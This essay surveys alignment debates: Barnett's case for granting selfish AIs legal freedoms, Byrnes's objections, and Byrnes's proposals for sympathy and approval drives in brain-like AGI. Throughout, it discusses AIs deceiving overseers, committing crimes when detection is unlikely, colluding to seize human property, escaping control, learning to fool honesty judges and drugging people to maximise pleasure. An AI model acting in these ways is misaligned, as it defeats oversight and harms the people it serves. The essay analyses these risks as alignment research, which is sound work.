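Punishment can make simulated agents avoid a berry, and perhaps laws and markets could likewise make selfish AIs behave well, as Barnett (2024) believes. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AIs able to plan and act independently may soon exist, and that some may have goals their makers didn't intend. Barnett argues that these AIs will have reasons to deceive us if we try only to control them. He suggests giving them legal freedoms so that they could pursue their goals openly.

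The legal scholar Peter Salib makes a related argument in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an AXRP podcast interview about a paper he wrote with Simon Goldstein. He thinks that how very capable AIs treat us will depend significantly on how we treat them, including the legal status we give them. He also thinks that treating AI systems simply as property, as we do now, probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

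Barnett's example is an AI of roughly human ability that cares only about paperclips. If it steals and gets caught, the authorities may shut it down, and it will then make no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. It is therefore better off working with people, even though it has no affection for them. Barnett allows that this wouldn't work for an AI that valued theft for its own sake, but he thinks few possible goals are like that.

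Byrnes replied that this was a bit like ending burglary by giving burglars our money. Whatever the law permits, an AI that wants something it forbids will look for ways to get it. Owning property would let the paperclip-maker get more paperclips, but it might get still more by also secretly starting a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick. Byrnes thinks we naturally expect an AI to resent being barred from owning property but happily accept a ban on making dangerous germs, because most humans would feel that way.

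He imagines an AI that could double its wealth through such a crime, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. Suppose that it cares only about its average wealth, and that it loses everything if caught. If it obeys the law, it keeps what it has, which we can call 1. If it commits the crime, it ends up on average with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it commits the crime. In general, a crime that multiplies the criminal's wealth by g pays unless the chance of getting caught is above

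1 − 1/g

To deter an AI system from a crime that would double its wealth, the authorities would have to catch it more than half the time. If the crime would make it ten times richer, they would have to catch it more than nine times out of ten. Institutions could deter small crimes fairly easily, but would have to be extremely good at detecting the most profitable ones.

Barnett thought such crimes would remain against an AI's interests. Humans will control most of the physical world for some time, so an AI that started a pandemic would risk severe retaliation. Humans may later have much less power, but then they will also be less of an obstacle. He pointed out that hunter-gatherers today rarely interfere with other people's plans. He also suggested that AIs might adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents, because each of them could become weaker than its successors.

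Byrnes objected to calling this rule a "norm". If no AIs care about the rule for its own sake, they will follow it only while someone has both the power and a reason to enforce it. The enforcers may also want to break it, and a large enough group of AIs could agree to abandon it, since they might all gain by taking what humans own and dividing it.

Byrnes believes human institutions avoid this problem because about 99 per cent of people are intrinsically motivated to keep and enforce norms. A judge who takes bribes has to worry about colleagues who would go to some trouble to expose him even if they gained nothing by it. Byrnes expects no future AGIs to have this motive by default, so a society of them would have to treat every guard and tax inspector as a potential thief.

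The 99 per cent is Byrnes's estimate for everyone except sociopaths and people like them, and no experiment has measured it. In the red-light experiments, about three people in ten broke the rule in all five situations. That doesn't refute Byrnes, because someone who ignores a pointless red light may still be horrified by bribery. But it shows that people's attachment to norms varies a great deal from one norm to another, which a single percentage doesn't reflect.

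Byrnes cites attempts at nation-building as evidence that institutions alone aren't enough. Outsiders can give a corrupt country a good constitution, but that doesn't make it as well governed as Switzerland. This suggests that laws depend on something in the population, though that could be people's expectations of each other. A driver in a corrupt city may bribe a policeman only because everyone else does, and would stop if he expected others to refuse. Barnett could accept this without assuming that anyone values honesty for its own sake.

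Barnett and Byrnes also disagree about how often dishonesty benefits people. Barnett thinks that people rarely plot against others because plotting usually fails, and that cheating spreads when it works. He gives the example of many students using ChatGPT to write their assignments although they know it is wrong. He says societies usually respond by changing the rules so that such cheating no longer works, and suggests that schools might make students work under supervision. Byrnes answers that most people have never seriously looked into how to profit from a crime, so they don't know how often they could. He says a former boss, whom he considers a sociopath, lied constantly and became head of research at a major university.

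One successful liar isn't enough to show how often people benefit from lying, and neither man has systematic evidence. But Barnett's example suggests that many people will break a norm once the risk is low and others are doing it. This is less reassuring about AIs than he intends, because if students with ordinary consciences cheat in large numbers, AIs without any conscience would presumably need even closer supervision.

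Another participant in the exchange suggested that companies and states might be a better model for selfish AIs. They often pursue their own interests ruthlessly, yet laws and treaties keep most of them in check. Byrnes replied that they also lobby to weaken those laws, and that humans still run companies and states. Even a chief executive who is indifferent to her customers has to breathe the same air they do. AIs wouldn't need air, and many copies of one AI could share the same goals and work together much more closely than the staff of any company.

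Researchers could test part of this dispute in simulations. *Punish and Voice*, a simulation of how people cooperate, gives its agents a built-in motive to follow norms as well as self-interest. Researchers could vary the share of agents with this motive across simulated societies, and let all the agents hide their violations, bribe enforcers and vote to change the rules. If well-designed rules survived even when no agent had the motive, that would support Barnett. Byrnes would expect the rules to collapse as the share fell, and the simulation might show whether they collapse when it is still near 90 per cent or only when it is near 10.

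## Building a norm-following drive into an AI

If honest institutions depend on people who care about norms for their own sake, developers could try to give AI systems the same motive. Byrnes, who has worked on this for years, imagines that someone has already built a brain-like AGI, meaning a general AI that learns by the same kind of algorithm as the human brain, and has asked him what to write in its reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he reasons that a sufficiently human-like AI can probably bring about a good future if people can, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build.

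### A drive that can adopt bad norms

Human drives have also produced many bad norms. Byrnes says he would probably approve of genocide if the people he respects did. An AI with a faithful copy of the human drive to adopt norms would therefore have morals that depended on whom it respected.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about philosophy and AI, raised a similar worry in 2021. He thought many AI researchers picture people as unsure of their values and eager to improve them by reasoning, which describes few people besides moral philosophers. He thought most people compete for status by displaying whatever virtues their group rewards. He quoted a passage from Will Storr's book *The Status Game* about Marie Stopes, a birth-control campaigner whom a British newspaper's readers voted Woman of the Millennium, and who had wanted to stop people she considered unfit from becoming parents.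 Part of Dai was more afraid of many futures in which AI does what people want than of one in which AI wipes out life.

One reader replied that people's real values are largely genetic and include some concern for others, and that the moral views they claim to hold are mostly moves in a game. Dai answered that this concern is often too weak to prevent atrocities. Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that malevolence and ideological fanaticism could survive even a long period of reflection, since some fanatics would consider giving up their beliefs the greatest possible evil.

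Byrnes would copy only part of human nature into an AI, leaving out the rewards for hurting enemies and picking fights with them. He would do this by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend" in the formula for his proposed circuit. An AI without spite could still stand up to a bully out of sympathy for the victim. But Byrnes suspects that such an AI might have trouble representing the feelings of spiteful people, so it might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

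Removing spite would not remove every cruel norm. Bicchieri describes a mother who hits her child because she fears the neighbours would think her soft. She acts from a wish for approval, which Byrnes would keep, and not from ill will. He would have to rely on sympathy to counter that wish, and in her case sympathy is too weak to stop her.

### Copying values or copying how people acquire them

An AI built in 1700, when most Europeans accepted slavery, would still defend slavery today if its engineers had copied the values around them and fixed them in place. If they had instead copied the human drive to acquire values, the AI might have changed its mind as people it admired turned against the slave trade. But that drive would also be dangerous now, because an AI that had it could drop its objection to slavery if it came to admire people who wanted slavery back.

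*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people reliably learn what counts as high status, although the signs of it vary between cultures. Evolution apparently made people want something without specifying in advance what it would look like. This is encouraging for an engineer who hopes to do something similar with an AI, but much less so for anyone who wants to know what the AI will end up valuing.

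Another approach is to build an AI that studies human values and serves them, without having human drives itself. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's long-standing version, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would predict what we would want if we knew more and thought faster. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes using evolutionary psychology to define "human values" instead. Byrnes's practical objection to Yudkowsky's version is that he doesn't know how to make a brain-like AGI want a complicated goal described in ordinary language, whereas he has at least a rough idea of how to make one respond to people's feelings.

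### Why sympathy needs a counterweight

Byrnes thinks it would be disastrous to give a machine only Sympathy Reward, which would make other people's pleasure feel good to it, even though this would be the simplest way to build a kind machine. The machine would want as much pleasure in the world as possible, and could get it by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. It might also kill us and use the material to make something that feels more pleasure than we do.

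Byrnes wants Approval Reward as a counterweight because he thinks it makes people care about what others want as well as how others feel. A doctor who takes pride in respecting her patients won't drug them against their will, even if they would enjoy it. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he offers Approval Reward as the main reason people don't always pursue their goals ruthlessly.

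A wish for approval can also make an AI ruthless, since a powerful AI could get more approval by deceiving people. Byrnes answers this in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) with the example of Alex, who is proud of his honesty and greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking he is honest, and Hugh would then be pleased with him. But Alex has to decide now, and when he considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. This makes the plan feel bad, so Alex is less likely to carry it out.

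The researcher Abram Demski had described the general idea in 2018, building on work by Paul Christiano. An AI that tries to win a person's future approval has a reason to brainwash that person. If it instead judges its plans by the person's present opinion, it rates brainwashing badly, because the person doesn't want to be brainwashed.

No human could check the millions of plans such an AI would consider, so it would need a learned imitation of Hugh, which might be wrong. One reader objected that nothing corrects imagined approval when it drifts away from what is good. Byrnes replied that he was only studying how a brain manages this at all, not offering a plan for building safe AI. The example also works only if Alex imagines that Hugh knows about the trick. The cyclist who takes drugs imagines cheers from a crowd he has fooled, and an AI might do the same.

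### Two routes to pride

For pride to keep an AI honest, the AI has to be proud of the right things. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities think knowing about wine is wonderful. He becomes proud of knowing about it much as Sam became proud of his baggy jeans, first through his friends' approval and then by imagining that approval.

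On the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves drinking wine. Byrnes suggests two ways this could turn into pride. Bob may find people who talk about wine exciting, start to admire them, and then enjoy imagining their approval. Or his delight in wine may spill over into his thoughts about how he appears to others. Byrnes used to attribute this spillover to a mistaken assumption that other people share one's tastes. But a clever AI would soon correct that mistake, so he now leans towards some kind of interference between thoughts, which might last. He is still unsure how it works.

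The desire-first route complicates the argument from comfortable shoes. Nearly everyone likes comfort, so we might expect many people to take pride in their comfortable shoes and look down on those who wear tight ones. Byrnes could say that comfort is too dull to make people admire others who enjoy it, since his theory ties admiration to excitement. That would explain why people are more often snobbish about wine than about slippers, but it also means that pride can begin with what a person enjoys, not only with what her friends approve of.

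An advantage of the person-first route for an AI is that engineers could choose whom it admires, which parents can't do with teenagers. But Byrnes expects an AI on this route to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. Suppose Hugh praises 100 of the AI's answers, but in 20 of them the AI hid a weakness that he failed to notice. The AI came across well to Hugh all 100 times but was honest only 80 times, so the praise fits "come across well to Hugh" better than "be honest". Coming across well is also easier to learn, because how the AI comes across determines what Hugh does next. If the AI learned to be honest first, engineers could stop the training at that point, but Byrnes doubts this would happen.

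Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. Engineers could give an AI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding, and hope that it becomes proud of being honest and clear with people. Any capable AI would avoid confusion anyway, because confusion gets in the way of its goals, so the pride would be the useful part. Byrnes believes he became scrupulously honest this way himself, and he admits the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar.

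One man's account of his own honesty is weak evidence for an AI design. A scientist who hates confusion can still invent data to support a theory he is sure is right, satisfying his own wish to understand while misleading everyone else. Byrnes is also uneasy about how roundabout the method is. He says that someone who knew about algorithms but nothing about humans would never think of making an AI honest this way.

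### What the AI would be for

Byrnes would use such an AI as an adviser. It would have read-only access to books and websites, work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and tell people what it thought, whether or not they wanted to hear it. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but likes the alternatives even less.

An AI that only wanted people to be pleased with its advice would write whatever sounded convincing. An assistant that wanted to be helpful in the ordinary sense might not do much better, since most people don't call a friend helpful when he refuses to drop an argument. A third kind of AI could act on its own to make the world safe. Byrnes expects it would escape human control, so its idea of a good future would have to be almost exactly right. An AI that only gives advice leaves decisions to people, who may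 not believe it.

One reader of the notes preferred a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley that doesn't require social drives. Their AI would be risk-averse, so it would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes objected that the same preference could make it a bad adviser. An AI that would accept a risk of disaster later to be sure of $500 today would also flatter its employers for $500 when honest advice might annoy them. The reader answered that people could let the AI solve the problem itself, without approving each plan. Byrnes thought that this would simply set the AI free.

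### Three ingredients

To build something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, Byrnes thinks engineers would need three things:

1. The AI must have concepts that correspond to human emotions, and the reward function must be able to recognise them.
2. The AI must use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people.
3. Those thoughts must set off the reward, so that a friend's pleasure feels good to the AI, especially when the friend is thinking about the AI.

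The first is the hardest. An AI that watched enough videos of people would probably form some concept of embarrassment, but somebody would have to find that pattern among millions of numbers and label it. Byrnes leans towards this method. Engineers could also give the AI emotions of its own and let it learn to recognise them in others, as he thinks people do. He doubts that they could write the concepts by hand, because listing the emotions is easy compared with connecting each one to the sights, sounds and situations that go with it. A detailed account of how human emotions work would help with any of these methods, but nobody has one, and he doesn't know how to get one soon.

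Parts of the second ingredient exist already, since software can detect faces and speech. Engineers would use this software to tell when the AI was dealing with a person, and would probably also reward the AI for paying attention to people. For the third, Byrnes suggests that the AI could develop sympathy by watching videos, but would have to talk to living people to get their approval. Someone would ask it to solve a problem, and say "great!" when it did. He can think of only one method for each of these two ingredients, and both are modeled on a brain circuit that nobody has found yet.

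### Who would count as a person

People feel sympathy for some creatures and not for others. Byrnes thinks an AI might feel sympathy for too few things and care about people as little as most of us care about bacteria. It might also feel sympathy for too many things and use resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of humans.

He thinks the line in people begins with inborn reactions to faces, voices and touch, but friends and experience can move it. Someone who regards bees as little machines may begin to care about them after reading an essay about them or finding that her friends have started to care. People also have a motive to move the line inwards, because sympathy for a suffering person is unpleasant and ignoring that person avoids it. An AI with the same reward would share this motive.

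Engineers would have more control than evolution did, because they could test and adjust the detectors. Byrnes's instinct is to tune an AI to care about people but not about animals, which it would treat well only as long as people wanted it to. He thinks most people do want animals treated well unless that requires a sacrifice from them, but Barnett's remarks about slaughter suggest that this exception is large.

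Another reader of the notes pointed out that an AI's concern for people might fade with distance instead of stopping at a sharp line, so that it gave some weight to everyone but hardly any to foreigners. Such an AI might be devoted to one country's security and still pass every kindness test its makers thought to give it.

The AI might also seek approval from the wrong group. A reader of Byrnes's essay on Alex and Hugh suggested that copies of an AI might come to want one another's approval, and that their values could then drift away from ours. This danger seems serious if the drive leads an AI to adopt the norms of those it interacts with. If a thousand copies talked to each other all day and to humans once a week, most of the approval each copy received would come from other copies. Byrnes's plan to choose whom the AI admires would help only if the AI kept admiring them despite all its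 conversations with other copies.

### Honesty without the risk of shame

Byrnes gives arguments on both sides of whether an AI would stay honest once it was too powerful for anyone to catch. The pessimistic argument starts from his own experience. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed, and the picture comes to mind because it could happen. A far more capable AI could devise lies that nobody could detect, and might find being caught as hard to picture as we find an octagonal sphere. On this view, the desire for approval would keep people of similar power cooperating, but would not help humans who depended on such an AI.

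On the optimistic side, he worries about lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and isn't much bothered by annoying people when he contradicts them and is sure he is right. So fear of other people's anger can't be his main motive. He thinks he cares about being honest and correct, and dreads failing at that. Some people even behave well for the sake of Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into approving of them.

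The pessimist answers that imagined approval lasts only if real approval and real exposure occasionally reinforce it. People who live without company often become unstable or behave badly, and so do people with unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he governed Singapore for some 30 years and, in Byrnes's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. If humans do need real reminders, engineers might find the setting that creates this need and change it in an AI. Byrnes concludes that some pride can survive extreme differences in power, but only if it develops in the right way, so he is drawn to the desire-first route.

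Lee is a weak test because, as Byrnes says, he had less than absolute power, and he still had to consider voters and foreign governments. The experiments in which people followed rules in private don't settle the matter either, because those participants had grown up among people who could catch them. Another reader told Byrnes that he underestimated how much the police and people's dependence on one another contribute to good behaviour. Byrnes agreed, and said that he needs only some people to be good without such pressures, since they would prove that a brain can work that way.

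### Goals about outcomes against commitments about conduct

An AI with both rewards would have goals about how the world turns out, such as making people happy, and commitments about how it behaves, such as respecting their wishes. Byrnes's pessimist expects the AI to gradually get around its commitments to achieve its goals. If people's objections stop the AI from drugging them, it might make the idea a little more respectable every year until they stop objecting, without breaking a norm at any stage.

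The optimist replies that an AI proud of its integrity would notice and disapprove of what it was doing to people's norms. Human culture drifts because nobody is steering it, the optimist argues, but a single powerful AI could look ahead. The pessimist finds this suspicious, since the optimist first recommended these commitments for not being about the future. The optimist answers that a person can care about the whole story of her life, including how she treats people today and what she leaves behind.

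A reader of Byrnes's related work gave an example that supports the pessimist. Suppose the shortest way to work runs through a passage that smells terrible. A man who dislikes the smell will happily wear a mask that blocks it, because he has no objection to the route itself. Similarly, an AI that avoids lying only because the thought of lying is unpleasant may welcome a way to stop the thought from being unpleasant. To resist, it would have to want to remain an AI that minds lying.

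The optimist's most precise argument is about the strength of the rewards. Sympathy overrides everything else if it is strong enough and does nothing if it is weak enough, so some strength in between should let it matter without taking over. The pessimist accepts this argument but notes that it isn't conclusive.

A small calculation shows how it could fail. Suppose the AI scores a plan by

k × h − c

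where h is the happiness the plan produces, c is its cost in effort and injured pride, and k is the strength of sympathy. Doing nothing scores 0. Helping people in ways they accept produces 5 units of happiness at a cost of 2. Drugging them produces 100 at a cost of 50, mostly in pride. With k at 0.3 the AI does nothing, because both plans score below zero. With k at 0.45, helping scores 0.25 and drugging scores −5, so it helps. With k at 0.6, helping scores 1 and drugging scores 10, so it drugs them.

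Only a narrow range of k works here. If the AI later finds a drug that produces 1,000 units of happiness for the same penalty, drugging scores 400 even at the setting that used to work, and no value of k makes ordinary help the best plan. Pride could still prevent this if the AI felt worse about greater violations, or if it refused to weigh some acts against happiness at all. Byrnes considers the right balance an open question, and the calculation suggests that engineers would need to revisit it as the AI grew more powerful.

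### Whether its values should keep changing

Byrnes's notes end with two dilemmas he has struggled with. The first concerns an AI's immediate feelings that things are good or bad, which engineers would train with labelled examples. If they keep training these feelings, the AI will eventually learn the errors in the labels. For example, once it can fool the people who judge which answers are honest, each new label teaches it to fool them better. If the engineers stop training, the feelings will gradually lose their meaning as the world changes. An AI that learned to hate killing before anyone could copy a mind, for instance, might have no useful reaction to deleting one of two copies.

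Humans seem to mix the two. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a button. If he presses it, a planet of peaceful aliens will vanish, his wife will get a small bubble tea, and nobody will ever know. He refuses because the thought of their suffering is unpleasant, even though he will never meet them. He thinks his brain learned to recognise suffering around real people and that this learning pauses when no people are present. His compassion therefore extends to distant aliens, and their absence doesn't teach him to stop caring.

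The second dilemma is whether to fix an AI's values permanently. If engineers fix a value such as "torture is bad", they prevent moral progress and may build something that breaks when circumstances change. If they don't, they can't predict what the AI will want after it has learned things that nobody knows today. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) recommends that designers treat ethical principles as uncertain and evolving, because fixed objectives could make our present limitations permanent in more capable machines.

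Byrnes finds every option unacceptable, but points out that humanity would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. He leans towards continued learning and open values, which is how people already live. He hopes that the AI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about most, much as he has never smoked because he doesn't want to start wanting cigarettes. One reader suggested designing the AI to predict where a change in its values would lead, and to refuse the change if it would lead to torture.

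But an AI with foresight could guard a cruel norm it had picked up from people it admired as carefully as it would guard a good one. In a related exchange, Byrnes observed that we already entrust the future to each new generation without knowing what it will want. A critic answered that this has been tolerable only because later generations could correct earlier ones, whereas a powerful AI could make its mistakes permanent.

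### Human drives outside human lives

Human social drives develop in human bodies, at human speed, among people of roughly equal strength. Byrnes accepts that the same drives might produce different behaviour in a machine, so he doesn't think engineers can install them and assume the result will resemble a decent person.

Some people suggest raising an AI in a loving family. Byrnes replies that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end in serious injuries. A good upbringing works only if the learner has suitable innate drives. In 2017, David Jilk and colleagues proposed figuring out human social instincts, building them into an AI, and then raising it in a family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work as an upbringing, though he is not convinced a family is necessary. He also expects the upbringing to matter less once an AI has spent years in the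 world, just as adults who move away often drop their parents' habits.

A fast-thinking AI would have much less human contact relative to how much it thinks. Byrnes guesses that some people consider how they look to others 10,000 times a day. An AI that thought 100 times faster could do so a million times a day, but the humans around it would react no faster than they do now. If imagined approval needs real approval to keep it accurate, the AI's picture of what people approve of would be much more out of date than a friend's.

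It may be harder to give a young AI peers of equal strength. A child learns norms from playmates who can hit back, leave or tell everyone what he did. Engineers could let the AI practise with equally strong AIs, but it would then learn its norms mainly from machines. If it practised with humans instead, it would eventually discover that they could no longer do any of those things to it.
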